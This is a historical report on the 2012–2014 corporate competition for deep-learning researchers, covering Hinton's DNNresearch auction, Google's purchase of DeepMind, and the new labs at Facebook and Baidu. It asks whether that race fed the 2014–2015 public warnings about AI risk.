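# The 2013–2014 Corporate Race for Deep-Learning Researchers and the Rise of Concern about AI Risk

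## The question and its background

Between late 2012 and the middle of 2014, a few large internet companies competed for the small number of researchers who knew how to do deep learning, a way of training computer programs to find patterns in data such as images, sound or text. Google bought a three-person company that Geoffrey Hinton had formed with two of his students at the University of Toronto, and then bought DeepMind, a London start-up. Facebook set up an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun of New York University, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, hired Andrew Ng of Stanford. During 2014 and early 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned in public that very capable AI might escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Until then the idea had circulated mainly among a few philosophers, futurists and online writers.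 In this report, "AI risk" means this danger, not separate worries such as job losses or biased software.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence thought the hiring and the warnings were connected. In *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016), he wrote that Google's purchase of DeepMind set off "a chain of events" that led to a public debate about how far away we were from superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best human minds. But his short account includes other causes, any of which could have mattered most. Musk had invested in DeepMind, so he knew of the company before Google bought it. He had also read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. After Musk spoke out, other people who knew little about the technology joined in.

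### Deep learning and the ImageNet result

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. To train one, a researcher feeds it an example, compares the output with the right answer, and uses an algorithm to adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats millions of times. A deep network has many layers of units. Lawrence (2013), in *Facebook turns to machine learning*, compared these layers to the brain's visual system, where the first layers detect edges, later ones combine edges into parts of objects, and the last ones assemble the whole scene. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by an AI researcher who entered the field around this time, stresses that the network learns these features for itself. This matters because nobody knows how to write the right features by hand.

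Hinton and LeCun had worked on such models for more than 25 years, but they had lacked large amounts of data and, as Burden et al. (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, hardware that could handle bigger networks.

The yearly ImageNet challenge showed how much image recognition had improved. From 2010 it gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories, and scored the teams' programs on a separate set of pictures. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and the usual measure, top-5 error, is the share of pictures for which none of the five was right.

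In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network with 60 million weights. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the network's error as 16.4%, or 15.3% for a version trained on extra data. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using older methods, had 26.2%. Those methods had more or less stopped improving, since the winning error had fallen only from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and Tokyo's 2012 figure was slightly worse than that. The organisers call 2012 a turning point, and the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks. By 2014 the best error was 6.7%. A trained person gets about 5% wrong, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The 2015 winner beat that figure, and the organisers retired this part of the contest in 2017.

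The network only labeled photographs, which doesn't look like much of a threat to anybody. Specialists learned from it that a program with very little hand-written knowledge about images could beat programs with far more. Companies also saw that the method was worth buying, and Google soon bought the firm that Hinton's team had set up to exploit the advance.

### DeepMind's Atari program

The other result that people often name as a trigger came from DeepMind, whose stated aim from its founding was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described a program that taught itself to play seven video games from the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980.

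The program started without the rules of any game. It received the last four frames of the screen, shrunk and turned to grey, together with the changes in the score and a list of possible joystick moves. For each move, a deep network produced a number, written Q, which estimated how much reward would follow from making that move now and playing well afterwards. Training pushed each estimate towards a target:

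$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward the move has just earned, s′ is the situation that follows, a′ stands for the moves available there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A move's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. Because each estimate depends on the one after it, credit for a point scored now can pass back to a move made much earlier.

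Two other techniques made this workable. The program began by moving at random and slowly cut the share of random moves to a tenth, so that it explored before it relied on what it had learned. It also stored its last million experiences and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive moments in a game are so similar that learning from them in order can fail. Training ran for ten million frames per game. The design and settings were the same for all seven games, except for one small change for Space Invaders, where the program had been skipping exactly the frames that showed the lasers.

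The average scores below come from Mnih and colleagues. The human figure is an expert player's median after about two hours with each game.

| Game | Random play | Program | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

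The program beat the expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues call its Beam Rider play close to human, which is generous because it scored only a little over half as much as the expert. On Q*bert and Seaquest it scored a tenth as much or less, which they attribute to those games needing a long-term strategy. Later accounts have sometimes exaggerated the result. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits the 2013 program with human-level play on six games, but six is the number of games on which it beat earlier programs. The same textbook notes that researchers reported success on 57 Atari games in 2020.

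For someone wondering about AGI, this result was more suggestive than ImageNet, because the program acted instead of labelling and one design handled several different tasks. It is also much harder to separate from the race, since Google bought DeepMind the month after the paper appeared. Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014), written by a team trying to copy the program, remarked that the paper was almost the only thing anyone knew about the company. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) explained the games as part of a story about the purchase. Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games* recommended a video clip of the Breakout program, taken from a talk that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave in 2014. Many outsiders must have heard about the result and the purchase price together.

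### Attention and credibility

A subject can get a lot of attention without anybody taking it seriously. Media researchers call this attention salience. McCombs writes in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that readers learn how much importance to attach to a topic from the emphasis editors give it. The political scientist Bernard Cohen, quoted in Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, observed in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. Credibility, by contrast, is how far people think a claim deserves to be taken seriously, whether or not it is in the news.

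In the last week of November 2012, AI risk attracted press attention but was not widely taken seriously. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) reported that Cambridge academics were proposing a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which would examine dangers to human survival, including AI. A forum post, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge* (2012), counted 119 news sources on the story within about two days. Much of the coverage was mocking. One headline announced a "Terminator centre", and The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) added "believe it or not" to its summary of the plan.

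A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics tried to explain the reaction. It argued that people sort claims by surface features and reject those that look silly before weighing them. A claim can look silly because taking it up would associate the listener with low-status people or ideas, and the post added that important people may be more prone to this reaction. If that is right, the hiring race could plausibly have led to the warnings, because a subject on which Google had just spent hundreds of millions of dollars was no longer low-status, whatever one thought of the arguments.

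The philosopher Price, one of the centre's founders, is an example of credibility without salience. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) traced his interest to a taxi ride in the summer of 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to build Skype. Tallinn told him that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price already knew the argument that machines might improve themselves until they left humans far behind, but he had never met a down-to-earth person from the software business who was so worried by it. No newspaper was involved, and the ride took place more than a year before the ImageNet win. The concern became credible to Price in the sense that he decided it deserved serious work, although in 2013 he still thought Tallinn too pessimistic.

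The credibility of a warning also depends on its audience. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the main AI textbook, raised the danger of AI on a panel at a large AI conference in 2013. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, deep-learning researchers dismissed him as old-school, and Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the field's three best-known researchers, all played down the risk. Anyone alarmed by the bidding for deep-learning researchers was therefore drawing a conclusion that the most famous of those researchers rejected.

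The relevant audience is elites, meaning technology founders and executives, prominent scientists, large donors, senior journalists and policymakers. They could start laboratories, pay for research or raise the subject with a government. The term excludes the general public and rank-and-file AI researchers.

### Three versions of the claim

The boldest version of the claim is that the race was the main cause of elite concern, and that without the bidding most of the founders, donors and scientists who took up AI risk in 2014 and 2015 would not have done so. This version relies on an inference that MIT Technology Review drew in the week of the DeepMind purchase. Large companies would not spend so heavily on talent unless they expected a powerful edge from it, so perhaps it was time to wonder what the first owner of "a true AI" would do. If this version is right, elite concern should be rare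 before the purchases made news and rise soon afterwards. People should mention the purchases when they explain why they became concerned, at least in private. Other hiring booms in AI, such as that of the 1980s, should have produced similar alarm. Finding many founders and donors who were already worried before 2013 would be strong evidence against it.

A more modest version is that the race made people readier to accept arguments that had been around for decades and that they met elsewhere. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion", and Burden et al. trace the idea from him to Bostrom. They also recall that Martin Rees, the astronomer who helped found the Cambridge centre, had once placed the leading prophets of such an explosion at or beyond the visionary fringe. If this version is right, an argument that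 failed to persuade people before 2013 should have persuaded similar people afterwards. When asked for reasons, they would cite the argument and mention the race only in passing, as a sign that AI was moving fast or that serious firms believed in it. This version could hold even if the 1980s hiring boom caused no alarm, because it expects a boom to cause alarm only where someone has already worked out the case for worry.

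The explanation that hiring made people ready to take AI risk seriously has a weakness. Readiness leaves few traces, so a lack of evidence can't count against the explanation, and only the before-and-after comparison can really test it. A rival explanation is that technical progress, rather than hiring, made people ready. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, suggested that his book "struck a nerve" perhaps because AI had recently made striking advances.

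The third possibility is that the race changed what people feared and who acted, but not whether people believed in AI risk. People who already took the risk seriously would have learned from Google's purchases that one company might get to AGI first, and some would have decided to do something about it. The question in Technology Review fits this version at least as well as the first, since it concerns a company's power over everyone else more than a machine that nobody can control. If this version is right, the worry should date from before the race and only the activity from after it, and the reasons people gave for acting should be about Google, secrecy and control. Later booms would shift the same worry to whichever company or country was hiring, but would persuade few new people.

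The second and third versions can both be true, of different people or even of the same person. Under any of the versions, what people say about their own motives needs to be read with care. A donor who was impressed by Google's spending might still quote Bostrom, because citing an argument sounds better than citing what a company spent. If a published warning doesn't mention the purchases, that is therefore only weak evidence that they had no influence, though their absence from private letters would be stronger evidence.

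### Rival causes

Single technical results are the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because the ImageNet win helped start the race. The test is whether elites would have worried as much if Krizhevsky's network had won but no company had bid for researchers. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a paper on the theoretical limits of controlling a superintelligent machine, attributes the revival of talk about catastrophe to advances in AI, without mentioning hiring.

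Sources most often credit Bostrom's book with the rise in concern. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) says that famous scientists and engineers spoke up "following" the book, and *AI*, a University of Oxford case study written to demonstrate the impact of the university's own research, credits it with a worldwide debate. But according to the dates in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), Hawking, two other physicists and Russell published their warning in April 2014, three months before the book came out.

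Private contact with researchers or with people already worried is a third candidate, and Price's taxi ride shows that such contact could spread concern even when no company was being bought. Films are a fourth. *Timeline of AI safety* lists *Ex Machina* with Musk and Hawking among the sources of mainstream attention in 2014, although the film opened in British cinemas only in January 2015, after both men had spoken. The last candidate is what economists call an information cascade, in which famous people repeated one another, each assuming that the one before had good grounds. By December 2014 the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) was tracing the media buzz to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book, with no mention of Google.

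## How Google bought Hinton's company and DeepMind

For years the public knew very little about Google's purchase of Hinton's company, DNNresearch, which limited the alarm it could cause. When the news came out in March 2013, nobody gave a price or mentioned that other companies had bid. When Google bought DeepMind ten months later, the press reported a price within hours.

### The auction at Lake Tahoe

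Most of what is known about the sale of DNNresearch comes from Hinton and one reporter, Cade Metz. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021), a Wired extract from his book *Genius Makers*, tells the story mainly from inside Hinton's hotel room. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that drew on interviews with more than 80 people, also covers the sale and cites documents detailing the auction. The accounts disagree in places, and their agreement elsewhere isn't independent confirmation because they share an author.

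Baidu was the first company to try to recruit Hinton. Days after Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever published the paper on their ImageNet network, Kai Yu, a Baidu researcher who had met Hinton at an academic workshop, told his superiors to hire him as quickly as possible. Yu put Hinton in touch with a Baidu vice-president, who offered $12 million to employ him and his two students for a few years, according to three people familiar with the offer who spoke to The New York Times. In the Wired account, Hinton asked Baidu whether he could look for other offers before accepting, and Baidu agreed. In the later account, he turned Baidu down. Either way, the offer changed his idea of his own price. He said, "We did not know how much we were worth."

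Other companies, including two of Baidu's big American rivals, were already calling Hinton's office to ask what it would take to hire him and his two students. Hinton realised that such companies would pay far more to buy a firm than to hire a few academics, and with his students' encouragement, the three formed DNNresearch. It had no other employees, no product or plans for one, and a website that showed only its name. A buyer would be acquiring it almost entirely to employ its people.

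In December 2025, Hinton discussed the auction with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), according to *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* by Jacobs, who moderated. TeamDay's summary, *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, reports Hinton saying that they had incorporated to get acquisition money rather than salary money, and that "one's 10 times bigger than the other". The difference was much smaller in his own case. The final price of $44 million was a little under four times Baidu's offer, and the comparison is loose because Baidu was offering pay for a fixed period of work.

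A Toronto lawyer told Hinton he could push up the price by hiring a professional negotiator, which risked annoying the buyers, or by holding an auction. Hinton chose the auction and ran it from room 731 of Harrah's casino hotel during the NIPS conference at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old company that few people had heard of. Alan Eustace, Google's head of engineering, flew his own plane to Tahoe that week. He and Dean had dinner with the three researchers, mainly to assess Krizhevsky and Sutskever, whom they had never met.

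Each day Hinton set a time for the bidding to start, and the companies sent their bids by email. After each bid, they had an hour from the message's time stamp to raise the price by at least a million dollars. If nobody did, the auction was over. Hinton didn't tell any bidder who the others were. Microsoft seems to have guessed that Google was one of them, since it complained before bidding that Google might read the bids in Hinton's Gmail account.

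DeepMind offered its own shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. In the Wired account, the price then rose to $15 million and $20 million, Microsoft left and came back, and at about $22 million Hinton paused the auction to talk to one of the bidders. Half an hour later Microsoft left for good. At $24 million, an executive in Beijing took over Baidu's bidding from Yu. Baidu and Google kept bidding through $25 million, $30 million and $35 million, with each bid arriving a minute or two before the deadline. Hinton cut the time allowed for each bid to 30 minutes, and the price rose a million at a time from $40 million to $44 million.

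Metz and colleagues report that Microsoft left much later, quitting as the price passed $30 million, rejoining at $37 million and then dropping out again. Their account is probably the better one because they used the auction documents. The timing affects how many bidders were willing to pay much more than $22 million for three deep-learning researchers, which was only two in Wired's account but three in theirs.

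Close to midnight, with the price at $44 million, Hinton suspended the bidding so that he could sleep. The next day he emailed to say that the restart would be late, and about an hour later he emailed again to say that the auction was over. He had decided overnight to sell to Google at $44 million, although at least one bidder would probably have gone higher. Google's own people thought he was joking, because the bids were still climbing. He told Baidu only that he would forward any further messages to his new employer, which he did not name. Hinton explained that finding the right home for the research mattered more to him than getting the highest price, and his students agreed. He later admitted that he had wanted to sell to Google all along. Yu had guessed this, since Hinton's bad back would have kept him from travelling to China.

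### What outsiders learned in 2013

The University of Toronto announced in a press release of 12 March, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), that Google had bought Hinton's company for its research on deep neural networks. Hinton would divide his time between Google and the university, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google. The deal would also support Hinton's graduate students, and it followed a $600,000 gift from Google to his research group. The university gave no price and did not mention an auction or any rival bidder.

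News reports added little detail about Google's purchase of DNNresearch. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), by the news agency AFP, said the purchase could help Google's search engine understand that someone asking for "laptops running Windows" wanted a computer with certain software. It also quoted Hinton, who wanted to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation". The Next Web's *Google acquires Canadian neural networks startup DNNresearch* (2013) noted that the financial details were secret. The headline of PhoneArena's *Google purchases neural network startup to make Skynet smarter* referred to the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, but the article was about speech and image recognition. Newspapers had made the same joke about the Cambridge centre less than four months earlier.

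The people who knew more had agreed to keep quiet. On the flight to Beijing after the conference, Yu arranged to sit next to Li Deng, a Microsoft researcher who had also played a part in the auction. They talked about deep learning for hours, each trying to find out what the other knew without admitting that his own employer had bid. When someone asked Hinton in 2017 to name the bidders, he said he had signed contracts with Microsoft, Baidu and Google promising never to reveal whom he had talked to. His answer identified three of the four bidders, but Metz could still present the part played by the fourth, DeepMind, as a revelation in 2021.

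The question Hinton was asked in 2017 shows that word of an auction had got out by then, but outsiders may not have known of it, or of the price, in time for the warnings of 2014 and 2015. A physicist or wealthy donor who followed the news in 2013 would have read that Google had hired a Toronto professor to improve its products. In those years, the $44 million could have impressed only the few people who had heard about it privately, including executives at the three large companies and Hassabis at DeepMind. DeepMind's investors may have heard too, since the company was bidding with its own shares, but neither of Metz's accounts covers this.

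Most of these insiders seem to have drawn a lesson about commercial value. Yu, for instance, was content to have lost because he believed the contest had helped his superiors see deep learning as he did. Metz calls the auction a starting gun, and it may well have been one for Baidu and Microsoft, but neither account describes anyone at those companies becoming more worried about AI. Hassabis drew a different lesson because he was already worried about AI.

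### Why DeepMind sold

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. They had its dangers in mind from the beginning, and believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to build it. Metz and colleagues report that all three had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leading figure in an online community that worried about AI. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose venture firm agreed to invest £1.4 million in DeepMind, its first major funding. Hassabis always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its work from becoming dangerous.

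The auction upset this plan. DeepMind had tried to buy the Toronto researchers with shares, and companies with cash had outbid it almost at once. Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis took the $44 million price as a sign that rich companies were determined to buy the best AI researchers, and that he decided he had no choice but to sell. He was already worried about AI, but the race changed how he tried to guard against the danger. Having given up on independence, he tried to get safeguards into the terms of a sale. This fits the third version of the claim, in which the race changed what worried people did but persuaded few others that AI was dangerous.

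It is also a founder's account of why he sold, told about a decade later, and he had other reasons to sell. Hassabis made $136 million from the sale, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. That sum might well have persuaded him to sell regardless of what he thought about the market for researchers. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook offered the founders more.

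Accounts differ on how the approaches to DeepMind began. According to three people who spoke to the New York Times reporters, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company by the end of 2012. If they remember the date correctly, Hassabis had at most a few weeks after the auction in early December to absorb the result, drop a principle he had always preached to his staff and hear from both buyers. It seems more likely that at least one of them was interested before the auction. The auction might then explain why Hassabis was willing to listen, but not why Google or Facebook approached him.

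Two accounts of Google's interest don't mention the auction. According to Metz and colleagues, Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, saw a demonstration of the program that played Atari games and wanted to get involved. *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, relays the book's account, in which Musk may have prompted Google's interest by boasting to Page about his stake in DeepMind. Both could be true, with the boast leading to the demonstration. The Atari story is somewhat hard to reconcile with the date, however. DeepMind published its Atari paper in December 2013, so if the demonstration started everything, Page must have seen some version of the program about a year before publication. Otherwise his interest in the company either had another cause or began later than the three people recall.

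The accounts agree more about the end of the negotiations. Hassabis and his co-founders set two conditions. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Google offered $650 million. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept the conditions, and DeepMind went to Google. *Book review* also reports that Facebook offered more money. A larger payout to the founders does not necessarily mean a higher price for the company, so Facebook's offer was not necessarily better for all of DeepMind's shareholders.

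### What the press reported in January 2014

Google confirmed the deal only after a reporter asked about it. Gannes (2014) broke the story in *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M*, published on the technology news site Re/code on the afternoon of Sunday 26 January 2014. Unnamed sources told her that Page had led the deal himself and was largely buying talent. Google declined to specify the price. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*, reported that Google also declined to give them a price and that Re/code had not disclosed the source of its $400 million figure. By the next day, Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind* had cited both that figure and a report in The Information, a subscription technology news site, that the price was more than $500 million.

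| Price | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Gannes, January 2014 | Not stated; Google would not comment |
| Over $500 million | The Information, January 2014, via Slashdot | Not stated in Slashdot's summary |
| $650 million | Metz and colleagues, 2023 | A history drawing on more than 80 interviews |
| $650 million | Knowles, 2026 | Review of Mallaby's book |

Part of the gap may come from confusing pounds with dollars, since £400 million was worth about $660 million in January 2014. More reporting supports the later figure. On any of these figures, Google spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a company that, according to The Information, had about 75 employees.

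Readers could learn much less about what Google had bought. DeepMind's website was a single page that described general-purpose learning algorithms for simulations, e-commerce and games. Gannes described the company as about three years old, while Oreskovic and Roumeliotis dated its founding to 2012. Gannes also listed Tallinn, an investor, as a founder and left out Suleyman. SiliconANGLE's *Google gets smarter, acquires AI firm DeepMind for $400M* (2014) described DeepMind as a specialist in games and e-commerce algorithms. It called the purchase puzzling at first glance and the price steep for a young company that had made few headlines, but argued that Google might have been very clever.

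Other reports made the deal look routine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted it as Google's ninth robotics-oriented purchase in little more than a year and called $400 million small beside the $3.2 billion Google had just spent on Nest, a maker of smart-home devices. Slashdot's contributor thought it unclear what exactly the start-up would bring to Google, but thought the deal fit with the company's hiring of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

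This makes it less likely that the price alone alarmed people. MIT Technology Review did ask that week what the first owner of a true AI would do, so readers could have inferred from the heavy spending that the technology was powerful. But they could just as easily have concluded that a company with $56.5 billion in hand was buying another toy, which is roughly how the Monitor described it. Readers were more likely to see the purchase as a bet on AGI if they already knew that DeepMind was trying to build it, and most of the people who knew that in January 2014 were investors, AI researchers or readers of a few websites.

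### The ethics board

Within a day of the announcement, The Information reported, based on a leak, that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. This agreement connected the sale directly to AI risk. Gannes's first report had not included this detail.

Some journalists took the new board as a sign that DeepMind's founders were afraid of their own field. The Huffington Post wrote in its headline that week that the board might save humanity from extinction, and the article quoted Legg, who had called AI the number one risk of the century in an interview before the sale. Few people outside a small online circle had paid attention to the interview when it appeared, but Google's purchase of DeepMind made Legg's opinion news.

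An outsider could have learned more from the promised ethics board than from the price. A buyer might pay a high price for technology it expected to be valuable, even if it was perfectly safe, but a demand for oversight suggests that the people building it thought it could do serious harm. Google's agreement meant that it was at least willing to go along with them. The leak left the board's purpose unclear, though. The board might have dealt mostly with privacy, a natural worry about a company with so much personal data, or it might have been largely for show.

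Facebook's higher offer would have helped to answer the second doubt. It was the best evidence that the founders were sincere, because founders who turn down money to get a safeguard probably want the safeguard. In January 2014, however, the press reported only that Facebook had been interested in DeepMind and had lost, so outsiders did not know that it had offered more.

The worry about AI among DeepMind's founders dated from 2010 or earlier, and it shaped the terms of the sale. Reports of those terms then brought the worry to a much larger audience. The deal could therefore have caused concern about AI risk among people who read about it, but not among Hassabis and his colleagues.

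The board played no part in the warnings that Hawking, Musk and Gates gave in 2014 and early 2015, because it had not yet met. Anyone it impressed before its first meeting was responding to a promise. According to three people familiar with that meeting, it took place on 14 August 2015, more than 18 months after the sale, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company.

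Page and Musk both attended the meeting. Musk had made a profit on his DeepMind shares but had no further control over the company, and before the end of the year he helped found a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Metz and colleagues mention no second meeting. DeepMind's founders kept seeking a stronger guarantee of independence. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that, after years of negotiation, Google had turned down their request for a legal structure that would have given the company more autonomy.

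## New laboratories at Facebook and Baidu, and the price of researchers

Facebook began building an AI laboratory several months before it lost DeepMind to Google. Baidu, which had lost the auction for Hinton's company at Lake Tahoe, hired Andrew Ng in May 2014. Both companies announced their new hires and let them give interviews, so this part of the talent race was far easier to follow than the auction. Outsiders learned who had been hired and what the companies wanted them for, but almost nothing reliable about pay.

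### Facebook's laboratory

In September 2013 eight people at Facebook were working on deep learning, in a new group called the AI team. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, described its purpose in *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013), which Salon reprinted from MIT Technology Review. His main example was the news feed, the personal list of updates that each user sees. From the roughly 1,500 updates an average user could have seen, Facebook's older software selected the 30 to 60 it rated most important. Schroepfer hoped deep learning would choose better, and thought it might also help people organise their photos. Srinivas Narayanan, an engineering manager, said the group would also do general research and make it public.

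Zuckerberg told investors about the group on 30 October. In Facebook's *Q3 FY2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013), his remarks on it take up a few sentences, after longer passages on internet access, search and messaging apps. He wanted AI to make sense of everything people shared on Facebook, so that the company could answer their questions. He also said Facebook was buying a firm that made speech-recognition and translation software. The call gave listeners little reason to think that Facebook was trying to build a machine as clever as a person.

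LeCun described his hiring in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, which he had founded. Facebook first called him and Bengio for advice on how to get into deep learning. When the company asked if he would like to join, he said he was happy at New York University and did not want to leave the city, and he suggested other people. He told Zuckerberg the same thing by phone. Later, when they met on LeCun's trip to California, he learned that Zuckerberg wanted a research laboratory with very ambitious goals. By then Facebook had also accepted LeCun's terms. He would remain a part-time professor, keep his students and continue teaching, and he would run the laboratory from New York, where Facebook had an office up the street. He gave up the directorship of the data science centre.

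LeCun was talking to his own university, so he had a reason to stress how reluctant he had been. But Facebook's terms support his account. It let him keep his university job and stay on the other side of the country from its headquarters, which a company with many good candidates would be unlikely to do. This is better evidence that researchers were scarce than most of the figures people quoted at the time, because Facebook gave something up.

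LeCun announced the appointment on 9 December 2013. His post, reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013), gave the laboratory the long-term goal of "major advances in Artificial Intelligence" and ended with "And we are hiring!" According to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, a report by the news agency AFP, the team would work in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, and LeCun would start in January. His NYU colleague Rob Fergus also took a job at Facebook. LeCun was still at the company almost 12 years later, when Fortune (2025) covered his reported departure.

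### Zuckerberg at the NIPS conference

The news came out while much of the field was back at Lake Tahoe for NIPS, a year after Hinton had run his auction there. Zuckerberg came too, and answered questions for half an hour at a deep-learning workshop. Braun (2013), a machine-learning researcher who followed the event from home, wrote in the blog post *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS* that the visit was partly a logical consequence of the past few years. Company researchers had long attended NIPS, and one Berlin fashion retailer had hired practically a whole year's worth of new PhDs from Braun's laboratory. But Zuckerberg was one of the most powerful people in Silicon Valley, and Braun thought his visit crossed a threshold.

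Alex Rubinsteyn, a bioinformatics researcher, disliked Zuckerberg's visit to NIPS. In the blog post *NIPS and the Zuckerberg Visit* (2013), he and a co-author complained of armed guards at the door and of accomplished professors reduced to an audience for a Very Important Person. So many people came that a neighbouring workshop paused to make room. They also described rumours of private meetings and secret acquisitions, and more talk of getting rich than Rubinsteyn had ever heard at an academic conference. He wanted the organisers to defend the boundary between universities and Silicon Valley.

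The organisers corrected some of this in the comments. The people running that workshop, not the conference, had invited Zuckerberg, and the conference had learned of his visit only a day or two before it began. He had registered like anyone else, and his session directly affected two of the 35 workshops. The co-author admitted that he had wrongly assumed the conference was involved. When MIT Technology Review covered the complaint seven weeks later, it repeated the detail about the guards but didn't mention the corrections.

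The complaint was about money and the culture of science. Some people in the audience also asked Zuckerberg about the danger of one company holding so much data about so many people. Max Welling, who had co-chaired the conference, replied at length in *The Role of Corporate Involvement at NIPS* (2013). He worried that outsiders would be unable to reproduce results based on a company's private data, and that funders would ask why they should pay for research Google could do with far more resources. He also wondered whether the best students should be improving ad placement when they could have helped cure diseases.

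Welling also counted access to the companies' data and computers among the advantages, because he thought researchers might need them for "the next leap in building truly intelligent AI systems". Someone afraid of AI could have been alarmed by the same idea that corporate money would bring powerful systems sooner.

### Baidu hires Andrew Ng

Baidu had been using deep learning for almost two years before it hired Ng. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), Kai Yu opened his Beijing laboratory in the middle of 2012, some months before he bid for Hinton's company. By November Baidu was using the method in voice search, where it cut errors by a quarter. A similar change cut errors in reading printed text by almost a third. Yu's networks also predicted which advertisements people were likely to click on, so Baidu could charge more for them. In April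 2014 Robin Li, the chief executive, told investors that the technology had helped raise profits. These commercial results were reason enough for Baidu to hire more people like Yu.

Yu, a friend of Ng's, urged him to join Baidu. According to Softpedia, which relied on a report in Wired, the first approach came when Ng visited Beijing in March 2013, the month Google's purchase of Hinton's company became public. On 16 May 2014, at the opening of a research centre in Sunnyvale, California, Baidu (2014) announced that it had appointed Ng chief scientist. He would lead a new AI laboratory there and two in Beijing, one of them Yu's Institute of Deep Learning under a new name.

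The announcement gave no budget. The figure of $300 million came from press reports, including *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup*, a San Jose Mercury News article that also mentioned plans for up to 200 employees. In August MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu would spend the money over five years on the laboratory and a development office on the same floor. Ng hoped to have 70 AI researchers and computer engineers in the laboratory by the end of 2015.

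Spread over five years, $300 million is $60 million a year. If the centre had employed 200 people from the start, that would have been $300,000 per person for salaries, computers and rent. Staff numbers would have grown gradually, so the real figure was probably higher, but the budget could still have paid very few employees as much as sports stars. Many reports left out the five years, which made the budget look much larger.

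Some of the same reports were also wrong about where Ng had been working. He had started the project known as Google Brain in 2011 while he was a Stanford professor, and *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes him as a consultant to Google at that time. In 2012 he co-founded Coursera, which offers university courses online, and he left that job for Baidu. In *A personal message from Co-founder Andrew Ng*, he told Coursera's users that he was stepping back from day-to-day work but would stay on as chairman. Baidu's announcement described his work at Google in the past tense. The Mercury News called him a former Google researcher on leave from Stanford, and EdSurge's headline, *Coursera Co-founder Changes Course* (2014), correctly linked the move to Coursera.

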